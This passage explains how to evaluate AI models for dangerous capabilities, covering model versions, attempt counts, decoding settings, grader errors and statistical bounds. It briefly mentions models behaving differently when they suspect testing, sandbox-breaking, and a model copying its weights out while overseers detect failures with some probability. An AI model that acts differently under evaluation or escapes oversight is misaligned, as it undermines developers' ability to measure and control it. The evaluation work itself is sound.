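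Three versions of GPT-4 used the same simple scaffold that let them run Bash commands and Python code. The base version's prompt also contained a demonstration of an agent at work. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

The base version scored 5% (±2 points), and OpenAI's June 2023 release scored 30% (±6 points). METR then tried to improve the later version with better tools and prompts, and with a second model that chose among eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose only to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance. OpenAI's post-training therefore raised the agent's score much more than METR's changes did, and about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

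The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the base model. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and thought better results were likely. The choice of tasks may also have inflated the gap, because METR kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a later post-trained model, had succeeded at least once. This filter could hide narrowing, because it would discard a task family that base models occasionally solve but post-trained models never do.

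GPT-4 is also several generations old, and OpenAI trained these versions before developers made wide use of RLVR. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a base model as an agent, but the 25-point gap is not a reliable estimate for current models. The pretraining data for newer base models may include many more records of agents at work, which would narrow the gap.

### Whether the replies answer the worry about rare solutions

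The forum debate was mostly about skills that a model conceals or declines to use, and about how well each version does on average. Coverage can narrow without any concealment, even while the average score rises. If the base model solved each of 20 tasks in a 200-task test on 1% of attempts, and the post-trained model never solved them, the loss would lower the average score by only 0.1 percentage points.

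METR's set-up could not have detected such a loss. METR ran each task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks, and once in larger families. A base model with a 1% success rate on a task would fail all three attempts 97% of the time. So the experiment does not show whether GPT-4's base version could solve any task that the June release could not.

A model can also lose solutions when developers reward the skill in question. Cheng and colleagues rewarded correct programs directly, and their model still lost a solution that its base version had found in more than a third of attempts.

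Reinforcement learning doesn't reward some skills. Users of GPT-4's base version have told of it naming the author of an unpublished draft from the text alone, a skill that would seriously threaten anyone who writes anonymously. These accounts are anecdotal, and none includes a controlled comparison with the released version. But a chat assistant is unlikely to guess unprompted who is writing to it, so an evaluator who tests only the assistant could easily miss the skill.

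The critics were probably right that the main test should use a helpful-only model, especially on long tasks. But their argument doesn't justify skipping the base model on short tasks, where it needs no skill as an agent and repeated sampling takes little compute.

### Testing a base model properly

An evaluator can't simply swap the base model into a test written for a chatbot. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* explains that base models can't handle a question on its own, so evaluators used to put worked examples in the prompt. Those examples can also narrow the results. If they all exploit the same type of software bug, the model will probably look for that type again. An evaluator can reduce this narrowing by preparing several sets of examples, dividing the attempts among them, and running some attempts with no examples, as Yue and colleagues did.

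Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, warn of methodological pitfalls in evaluating base models for reasoning. One basic difficulty is that a base model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a hard question might be another question, a joke or a student's wrong answer. A failed output may therefore not have been an attempt to answer. The evaluator should count non-attempts separately, because a better prompt might turn many of them into real attempts.

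Base models can also refuse requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused some of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The prompts were formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant. For one early model, LLaMA 1 7B, the researchers removed the usual opening line about a helpful and polite assistant so that it could not influence the model's responses. The chat layout may still suggest an assistant that declines, which is another reason to present the task as an ordinary document.

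The cost of sampling depends mostly on the length of the task. A thousand attempts at a short program, at 5,000 tokens each, use 5 million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for the company's latest models. At that price, the attempts would cost $200 per task.

On a task of 40 steps, a base model that gets each step right 80% of the time would finish about one run in 7,500, so the evaluator would need roughly 5,200 runs for an even chance of seeing at least one success. At METR's limit of 500,000 tokens per run, those runs would use 2.6 billion tokens and cost between about $20,000 and $100,000 at the same company's prices, depending on how much of the text the model reads rather than writes. Developers pay less than the retail price for their own models, but the ratio between the two tasks' costs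 would be similar.

### Intermediate checkpoints

If the developer saved a checkpoint after the model learned to follow instructions but before the main reinforcement learning, testing it can avoid some of these difficulties. This checkpoint can answer a bare question and use tools, and it may still produce solutions that later training made rare. It works with nearly the same prompts as the release model, so a difference between their scores is easier to interpret.

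Some checkpoints are also more capable than the model later released. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's system card for its November 2026 models, reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research and development than the released one. Thezvi thinks Anthropic may have weakened the release on purpose, but an unintended loss in later training or ordinary variation between checkpoints could also explain the difference. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who tested only the released model would have underestimated what Anthropic had already built.

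An earlier checkpoint can also understate the model's abilities, because it lacks whatever the model learned afterwards. Anthropic tests several checkpoints during training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company bases its final judgement on both the release candidate's abilities and the trend that led up to it. If the trend shows a sudden fall in a dangerous skill, that would be a good reason to look for narrowing.

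Testing many checkpoints creates a problem if the developer also uses the results to choose which one to release. *nostalgebraist's shortform* makes this objection to the alignment tests in Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude 4. If a developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes most of the tests, the released checkpoint is guaranteed to do so, and passing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

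The objection also applies to capability tests. Suppose five checkpoints each solve a dangerous task on 10% of attempts, and an evaluator gives each one ten attempts. Any one checkpoint has a 35% chance of showing no successes, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of the five will show none. If the developer releases a checkpoint because it had no successes and then quotes that result, the low score reflects luck. The evaluator should test the chosen checkpoint again with new attempts, and preferably new tasks.

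### The release model and its safeguards

The release model is the cheapest to test and the only version that includes all the training. But it can be hard to tell which model a test has measured. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as separate products with the same weights, and Fable has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, a different model answers it, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. An outsider who sends Fable 5.2 a set of exploit-writing tasks may therefore get a score for Opus 4.8. That score is useful for judging the safeguards, but it is almost no evidence of what Fable's own weights can do.

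Switching to Mythos removes only some of the obstacles. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards and reflecting the model's underlying capabilities, but it had learned to refuse during training, and these refusals lowered its scores on some of the weapons tests. Removing filters outside the model does not remove learned refusals, which only a helpful-only version deals with.

A release model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that, compared with other recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often produced text expressing suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Removing refusals would not necessarily remove that suspicion.

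### What helpful-only tests add

A refusal is poor evidence about a model's ability. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on online influence campaigns in July 2026, the fully trained model refused to take part, which left open whether it could have run a campaign. The helpful-only version took part but performed well below the level an autonomous operation would need.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that a helpful-only version of the model, with reduced safety training, did better than Opus 5 on the same kind of test and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models, and because it used simulated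 targets instead of people. Without the helpful-only versions, Anthropic would have seen only refusals and could not have identified a trend across models.

A helpful-only model differs from a base model because it has usually been through much of the same reinforcement learning as the release model. Solutions that became rare in the release model during that training will probably be rare in its outputs too. Developers may also build the helpful-only model from an earlier checkpoint, so that it lacks the latest improvements.

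Both limits matter in Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons tests of Mythos 5.1. Experts and non-experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help generally used the earlier helpful-only checkpoint, which Anthropic considered representative. Several automated scores for known weapons also came from it, while Anthropic ran its automated tests related to novel weapons on the final model. (Elsewhere in the same chapter, Anthropic writes that it ran all of these evaluations on the final version. The detailed account is more likely to be right, since it explains the reason for the exception.)

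The helpful-only model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic doubts that this significantly affected its conclusions. In the automated tests, the final model showed modest gains over its predecessor, Mythos 5, but the biology experts who had worked with both rated the newer model as equal or worse. That would be expected if the earlier helpful-only version was weaker than the final model, but a small panel could easily produce the same pattern by chance.

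### When a model keeps proposing the same design

Both experts and generalists in these exercises reported that the model rarely came up with new ideas and kept converging on the same design, however they prompted it. Anthropic concluded, partly because of this weakness, that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. Evaluators therefore have good reason to ask what causes the weakness.

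Reinforcement learning may have narrowed the range of designs that Mythos 5.1 proposes. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a base model used three strategies on a programming question, but only one of them after reinforcement learning. If something similar happened to Mythos 5.1, someone might still be able to get alternative designs from it by sampling enough or training it further.

Anthropic's observation doesn't show that this happened, because nobody gave the same assignments to the base model. The base model might have proposed the same design every time, or nothing useful. It's also possible that one approach dominates the scientific literature, or that the participants steered the model towards what they already knew. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version, but it readily saw similar ones in the final model, so the helpful-only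 training can't be the whole explanation. It says the difference between the two versions modestly lowers its confidence in the assessment.

A small panel also can't rule out rare alternatives. If a different design came up in 5% of sessions, there would be a 60% chance of it not appearing in any of ten independent sessions. Anthropic reports that better prompts and tools helped somewhat with the model's weaknesses, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort. This suggests that a little more prompting would not have been enough, but we don't know what thousands of samples or further training would have produced.

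A harmless problem would test the explanation better. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five teams used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. An evaluator could sample a hundred short proposals for that problem from the base model, a checkpoint before the main reinforcement learning, and the release model. Experts could then group the proposals by their central idea without knowing which version wrote them. If the earlier versions produced several workable ideas that the release model never did, narrowing would be a much more plausible explanation.

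Mythos 5.2 seems to have a related weakness. In passages of its system card that thezvi quotes, Anthropic reports that the model overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. In the same exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results concern people working with one version of the model, so they can't show whether an earlier version had a wider range of ideas.

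### Matching the version to the task

For short tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing an exploit for a known bug, the evaluator should run the main test on a helpful-only model from as late in training as possible. The base model should get the same tasks and the same number of attempts, with prompts suited to it. If it solves a task that the helpful-only model misses, the evaluator shouldn't treat the helpful-only model's score as the limit of what its weights can do, and should test whether fine-tuning that model recovers the solution. If no base model is available, the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning is the best substitute.

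On long tasks with tools, a base model will usually fail for reasons unrelated to the dangerous skill. The evaluator should run the helpful-only model on the whole task with the best available scaffold and compare it with a checkpoint that can follow instructions but has had little reinforcement learning. Both should have the same limits on attempts and tool use, as in PASS@(k,T). The base model is still useful on individual steps. If the trained agent gets through most of an intrusion but repeatedly fails to write one script, the evaluator can save the state of the task at that point and sample many versions of the script from the base model, as an attacker with both sets of weights could.

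Nobody can check thousands of attempts at open-ended expert work, because an expert has to judge each one. The experts should spend most of their time on a late helpful-only model and repeat some of the harmless tasks with the release model to see whether the helpful-only model is weaker. If the helpful-only model keeps producing the same idea, the evaluator should collect short proposals from earlier versions, remove the duplicates, and ask the experts to assess only the ideas that the late model never produced.

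## Choosing how many attempts to give the model

After choosing a version of the model, an evaluator has to decide how many attempts to give it at each task. The number should be based on the threat, and it can be large. If a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time, ten attempts have only a 2% chance of producing a success. With 256 attempts the chance is 40%, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500. In general, a 95% chance takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) attempts, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, or roughly 3/p when p is small.

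| Success rate per attempt | pass@10 | pass@256 | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost at $0.20 each | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | ~100% | 29 | $6 | $290 |
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 299 | $60 | $3,000 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 40% | 1,497 | $300 | $15,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 29,956 | $6,000 | $300,000 |

We estimated earlier that one attempt at a short program costs 20 cents. A long hacking attempt cost $10 on average in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. On a short task, an attacker with $300 could make 1,500 attempts and would probably find a solution that a ten-attempt test misses 98% of the time.

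### Who makes the attempts

To set k, the evaluator needs to know who would make the attempts, what each attempt would cost, what happens after a failure, and whether the person making the attempts could recognise a success.

A person looking for exploits in software on their own computer can make the most attempts. A failed attempt costs only what it takes to run the model, nobody else sees it, and a program can check immediately whether an exploit works. For this person, k is the budget divided by the cost of an attempt. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic spent about $20,000 on the search in which its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found the bug cost less than $50. The search may have found other bugs too, so these figures don't give a success rate, but an evaluator who paid for only a few runs could easily have missed the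 OpenBSD bug.

A second test of the same model shows how a small k can hide an older model's ability. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Anthropic gave two models five attempts each at turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, for a total of 250 attempts per model. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice. At that rate of 0.8%, an evaluator who made only ten attempts would have had a 92% chance of seeing no exploit from Opus 4.6. (Anthropic had switched off the browser's sandbox and other protections, so neither rate applies to a normal copy of Firefox.)

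Failures are riskier for someone using an ordinary account, because the company may notice the failed requests and close the account. But a released model has many users, and if 10,000 of them each try once at a task with a 0.2% success rate, about 20 will succeed. An evaluator worried about any user succeeding should therefore count the attempts of everyone who might try.

A person who has to test each answer in the real world gets far fewer useful attempts. Someone whose laboratory procedure takes two weeks to test can run 26 tests a year. If 0.2% of the model's answers work, a year of testing random answers has a 5% chance of success. Even a poor filter raises that chance considerably. If the person can rule out 95% of the bad answers on paper while keeping 90% of the good ones, about 3.5% of the remaining answers work, and 26 tests have a 60% chance of including one. The person needs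 only about 500 samples to get enough answers for those tests. The evaluator therefore has to estimate both how many answers such a person could generate and how many they could test.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes one way to build such a filter, which is to combine the scores of several imperfect checkers, such as language models acting as judges, to choose among many answers. Taking the most common answer works less well when the right one is rare. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each problem in a set of mathematics problems, and for many problems the correct answer was so rare that a majority vote could miss it.

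A model acting on its own might get only one attempt (k = 1), for example if it tries to copy its weights out of the developer's network and the first failure raises an alarm. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and overseers notice each failure with probability d and then stop the model, its chance of succeeding before it is stopped is p / (p + (1 − p)d). With a p of 0.2%, that chance is 0.2% if they notice every failure, 2% if they notice one in ten, and 17% if they notice one in a hundred.

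If a model has only one chance to act, the single-attempt success rate is the right measure of danger, and reinforcement learning usually raises it. Narrowing is more misleading when the evaluator is worried about a person who can sample the model many times and easily check which answers work. The two cases overlap if the model can rehearse, for example by testing its plan on a copy of the target system. The evaluator should then allow only one final action but plenty of time and tools to prepare for it.

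If several of these actors are plausible, the evaluator can give the model enough attempts to represent the most persistent one, then read the others' chances of success from the same pass@k curve. The choice of k also determines which rare solutions matter, as in the rule for choosing a Cover@τ threshold.

### When the actor can check each step

Many attacks consist of steps in a fixed order. Suppose there are five and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. An actor who can check each step and keep what works needs ten attempts per step on average, or about 50 in all. An actor who can check only the final result needs all five steps to go right in the same attempt, which happens once in 100,000 attempts. For a 95% chance of finishing, the first actor needs about 90 attempts at single steps and the second needs about 300,000 attempts at the whole task.

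An evaluator who made 1,000 attempts at the whole task would have a 99% chance of seeing no successes. That result would be accurate for the second actor but badly misleading for the first.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out how the risk grows in each case. Let B be the number of attempts at single steps, m the number of steps and p the small chance that each attempt succeeds. When every failure sends the actor back to the start, the chance of finishing is about B × p^m. When the actor keeps all progress, it is about (B × p)^m / m!. With four steps, doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

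They applied this to a published test in which two early Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. If a failure erases all progress, these results support 97.5% confidence that an actor making up to 169 single-step attempts has at most a 1% chance of finishing. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the actor keeps all progress, the same results support that conclusion for only up to ten attempts.

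Both calculations assume that the success rates measured from prepared starting points hold when the agent reaches those points by itself. They also assume that no hidden factor affects more than one step. If the same unknown fact about the target decides all five steps in the earlier example, and it favours the attacker 10% of the time, the attacker finishes the whole task 10% of the time, far more often than the estimated one in 100,000.

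In a network intrusion, the attacker can usually check each step immediately, for example by seeing whether a stolen password works. The evaluator should therefore let the model retry each step from a saved state. In laboratory work, an early mistake may show only in the final product, so complete attempts are more realistic for someone without the equipment to test intermediate results.

Even when the evaluator runs complete attempts, they should record how far each one got. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) gives an example from a security test of whether agents could reuse information they had obtained earlier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at this, but in most of its failures it had never obtained the information. If only 20 of 200 attempts reach the dangerous step, the evaluator has tested that step only 20 times and should choose k accordingly.

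### Why longer attempts can't replace more attempts

An evaluator can spend the same computing budget on a few long attempts or many short ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this choice at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The whole study covered 12 models and seven benchmarks.

Six of the models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, took five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. An overlapping set of ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Five of those ten also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Each model attempted every task five times under each set of conditions, with limits from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt became too long for the model's context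 window, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

Longer attempts helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark that evaluators already run with up to 16 million tokens, almost doubling the limit added only 0.3 points. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, so the study did not establish their maximum performance on those tasks.

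AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a task that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would use as many tokens as one attempt of 30 million, but would probably all stop partway through. If each attempt is too short to finish the task, its chance of success is effectively zero, and making more attempts won't help.

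Long attempts have a different weakness, which is that a model may keep returning to an approach once it has settled on it. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers within one attempt, but stopped an attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row. When the models got no feedback on whether their answers were right, repetition ended between 92% and 100% of attempts on three of the benchmarks, and very few ran out of tokens. Starting a new attempt gives the model a chance to choose a different approach, which matters most when the only approach that works is one the model rarely chooses.

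On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the researchers also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones at the same total budget. The last column gives the approximate budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
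| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where models simply answer questions. On the three where they work with tools, ten attempts did better only near the top of the budget range, once each attempt was long enough to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with ten attempts on FrontierMath, although that benchmark had only 12 problems. The study didn't make this comparison on hacking tasks, but these also require long work with tools, so they probably resemble the three tool-based benchmarks.

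A model that solves a task in 0.2% of attempts has only a 1% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues counted the tasks that each model could solve, they required at least two successful attempts, to exclude lucky results. That rule makes sense for comparing generations of models, but a safety evaluator should count a task as solved after a single genuine success.

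Feedback also affects how much a model can achieve in one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly within an attempt raised its score by 25 percentage points when the software told it whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when it didn't. If the actor in question would have an automatic check, the model should have the same check during the test.

An evaluator can choose the length of an attempt using cost per success, a measure that AISI credits to the security company Irregular. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the token limit rises, this cost usually falls at first, because more attempts have time to finish, and later rises, because failing attempts use more tokens. The most economical length for an attacker is the one with the lowest cost per success.

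Evaluators have to do this calculation separately for each task. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If every attempt used its full allowance, a success would take 40 million tokens on average with the short attempts and 167 million with the long ones, so the short attempts look better. But the 5% could mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest within 2 million tokens. An attacker who needs one of the other tasks done would then fail however many short attempts they made. An evaluator should therefore lengthen the attempts until the model stops solving new tasks, and then make as many attempts of that length as the actor's budget would allow.

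The lengths in these studies are probably too short for current models. The newest model McFadyen and colleagues tested, Mythos Preview, dates from April 2026, and AISI found that newer models made better use of large token budgets. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

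### How decoding settings hide rare solutions

Decoding settings change the probability of each possible next token when a model generates text. Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the original probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the likely tokens more.

Suppose a solution depends on a choice between two tokens, and the model gives the right one a probability of 1%. At a temperature of 0.6, that probability falls to about 0.05%, and the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of choosing it at least once rises from about 300 to 6,300. If the solution depends on two such choices, its probability falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 4.5 million.

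Another common setting, top-p, can remove the solution altogether. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95%, and discards the others. If the wrong token has a probability of 99%, it is the only one left, so the model can never choose the right token at that point, however many attempts it gets.

A higher temperature is not always better, because it also makes slips more likely. Imagine a program of 1,000 tokens in which each token has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake at a temperature of 1. An ordinary task needs only a program without mistakes, while a hard task also needs the 1% choice to go the right way. The success rates would be:

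| Temperature | Ordinary task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99% | 0.05% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.37% |
| 1.5 | 0.005% | 0.0002% |

An evaluator who tuned the temperature on ordinary tasks would choose 0.6, which would make the hard solution eight times rarer. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the best temperature was higher for a hundred attempts than for one.

Researchers often use different settings for exploring and for testing. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, a study of training on mathematics, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled at a temperature of 1.0 to get varied attempts to learn from, and at 0.1 with top-p at 0.95 for some of their tests. A temperature of 0.1 would reduce the probability of the 1% choice to about one in 10^20. This didn't matter for measuring typical accuracy, which was their purpose, but a safety evaluator who copied the test settings would never see a rare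 solution.

An attacker who holds the weights can choose any settings, so the evaluator should turn top-p off for at least some attempts and divide those attempts among several temperatures. If the threat is someone with an ordinary account, who can use only the settings the company offers, the evaluator should test those settings separately.

### How grading errors distort the count

Even a very accurate grader will make mistakes over many attempts. If it wrongly accepts 0.1% of failed attempts, a model that never succeeds still has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 1,000 attempts. A person should therefore examine every success the grader reports on a hard task, and there will usually be only a few.

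Successes that take many attempts deserve more suspicion. Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, answer mathematics problems up to eight times each, and a program accepted responses whose final answer matched the known one. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get the first accepted answer, and three people with doctorates in mathematics checked 100 accepted responses from each group. The checkers rejected 28% of responses in the group that took one or two attempts, 35% in the group that took three or four, and 49% in the group that took five to eight. Two language models acting as judges rejected far fewer in every group, and the stricter one rejected 24% in the last group.

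These percentages don't carry over directly to hacking, where only the exploit has to work, but software tests have gaps too. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when a grader accepts some wrong answers, this limits how much resampling until an answer passes can help. Suppose 0.2% of answers work, and the attacker's check accepts all of those and 1% of the bad ones. The first answer to pass will then work only 17% of the time, however many attempts the attacker allows. When false successes carried a penalty, they often found that the best number of attempts was below ten. These limits don't apply to an attacker who can safely try every answer that passes.

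Graders can also reject real successes, which is harder to notice because there are too many failed attempts to read. If a grader misses one success in five, a true success rate of 0.2% is measured as 0.16%, and the evaluator needs about 1,870 attempts instead of 1,500 for a 95% chance of recording a success. If a grader rejects a whole type of solution because its designer didn't think of it, extra attempts won't help. The evaluator can check for wrongly rejected successes by reading a random sample of the failures and by giving the grader correct solutions that use unusual methods.

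The choice of grader can matter as much as the number of attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an older open model produced 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests, and three graders scored the same answers. A search for refusal words counted every request as a success, because each had at least one answer without those words. A trained classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes, and a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 50%. Of the three standards, the last is closest to what a capability test needs, but a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong.

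### What three attempts can show

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of these choices. Reflection has published the weights of Beam, a large model, so anyone with suitable hardware can sample from it as many times as they like and change its decoding settings. In its automated biological tests, Reflection gave Beam and 12 other open models three attempts at each question or task, using each model's recommended sampling settings and highest level of reasoning effort.

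With three attempts, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success only if the model succeeds at least 63% of the time. If the model finds a solution only 0.2% of the time, the chance of seeing it is 0.6%. On the multiple-answer knowledge tests, Reflection averaged the three attempts, which gives a steadier estimate of ordinary accuracy but doesn't reward a model for an occasional success.

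Three attempts per sequence were enough on one agent task, in which the model had to divide DNA sequences into fragments that a laboratory could reassemble. Beam solved all ten sequences at least once, so more attempts could not have raised that score. It succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82.1%. Reflection left out two attempts that ran out of time. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate per attempt to 77% but would not change the number of sequences solved.

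Three attempts were clearly too few on another task, which tested whether models could get DNA sequences past suppliers' screening. Beam's average score was 27.9%, but the average of its best score on each sequence was 51.6%. Reflection concludes that Beam could produce relatively strong solutions but did so inconsistently. Part of the increase may come from grading errors, because three language models scored the attempts, and when scores are noisy, the highest score from three attempts tends to be too high. Still, the increase is so large that more attempts might have raised the best scores further.

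Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to making more attempts. Reflection generated over 100 million attempts during Beam's reinforcement learning, while this test used about 30. If each attempt cost $10, giving the model 300 attempts at each of the ten sequences would cost $30,000. A person would then need to check the highest-scoring answers.

The number of attempts also affects how Beam compares with other models. Reflection bases its safety judgement on whether Beam adds to the risk from existing open models. On the screening task, Beam ranked eleventh of the 13 models by average score but fifth by best of three. Reinforcement learning may have narrowed some of these models more than others, so the order could change again with the hundreds of attempts a determined user could make.

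## Interpreting a test in which the model never succeeds

The model may fail every attempt, however many the evaluator allows. These failures limit how high its success rate could plausibly be, but they don't show that the rate is zero.

As in the formula for pass@k, a model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can rule out any p that would make this record a surprise, usually taken to mean less than 5% likely. The highest p that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is:

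p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

| Failures in a row (n) | Upper bound on success rate | 3/n | Upper bound on pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | ~100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | ~100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | ~100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% | 26% |
| 58,000 | 0.0052% | 0.0052% | 5% |

The 95% describes how often this method gives a bound no lower than the true rate. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound in a particular test, which also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand. An evaluator who has seen an earlier checkpoint solve the task has good reason to expect a rate above zero.

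Only genuine attempts count towards n. If the model refused in 400 of 1,000 runs, the upper bound on its success rate when it tries is 0.5% rather than 0.3%. A grader that recognises only 80% of real successes raises the bound for 1,000 genuine attempts from 0.30% to about 0.37%.

### Planning the number of failures

The last column of the table matters most when an attacker can keep trying. After n failures, the upper bound on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n), which depends only on the ratio of n to k. If the attacker makes as many attempts as the evaluator did, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success is 95%, even though every one of the evaluator's attempts failed.

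Once the evaluator has settled on k, the number of failures needed to bring the bound on pass@k down to a tolerable risk r is:

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

An evaluator needs about 58,000 failures on a single task, with no successes, to show that 1,000 attempts at it have at most a 5% chance of producing even one success. At the earlier estimates of 20 cents for a short program and $10 for a long hacking attempt, that many runs would cost about $11,600 for the program or $580,000 for the hacking task. Showing that the chance is at most 1% takes about 298,000 failures. For many long tasks, evaluators are unlikely to pay for enough runs to support a strong claim about a persistent attacker through sampling alone.

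Dividing a long task into steps can greatly reduce the number of attempts a test needs. For example, a task might have four steps in a fixed order, and an attacker might be able to make 1,000 attempts at single steps. If each failure sends the attacker back to the start, the formulas of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give nine failed test attempts at each step as enough to put the risk below 5%. If the attacker keeps all progress, the evaluator needs 715 at each step, or 2,860 in total. Both figures apply only if the model never succeeds at any step in the test, and they rely on the same assumptions as the earlier calculations.

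The bound remains valid if an evaluator stops early or runs more attempts, as long as every attempt stays in the record. Discarding a success and restarting the count makes it invalid. One success in 1,000 attempts would raise the upper bound only from 0.30% to 0.47%, but it would prove that the model can do the task.

### Why adding up tasks misleads

Suppose the model fails ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. The evaluator has 500 failures, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the average success rate across the 50 tasks. The upper bound for any single task is still 26%, because the model had only ten attempts at it.

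The two limits are compatible. If the model succeeds 26% of the time on one task and never on the other 49, its average success rate is about 0.5%, and it will fail all 500 attempts (ten per task) about 5% of the time. An attacker who needs only that one task would have about a 95% chance of success within ten attempts.

The 26% limit holds for all 50 tasks at once, because a higher success rate on any of them would make 500 straight failures less than 5% likely. The limit no longer holds for every task at once if the model solved some of the tasks and the evaluator quotes a limit for each of the others. With 50 separate limits, a few will probably be wrong by chance. The evaluator can safely correct for this by dividing the 5% error allowance by 50, which raises the limit after ten failures to 50%.

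Even a low average success rate can be less reassuring than it looks. If the model had a 0.6% chance of success per attempt on every task, it would solve 99.75% of the tasks given 1,000 attempts at each.

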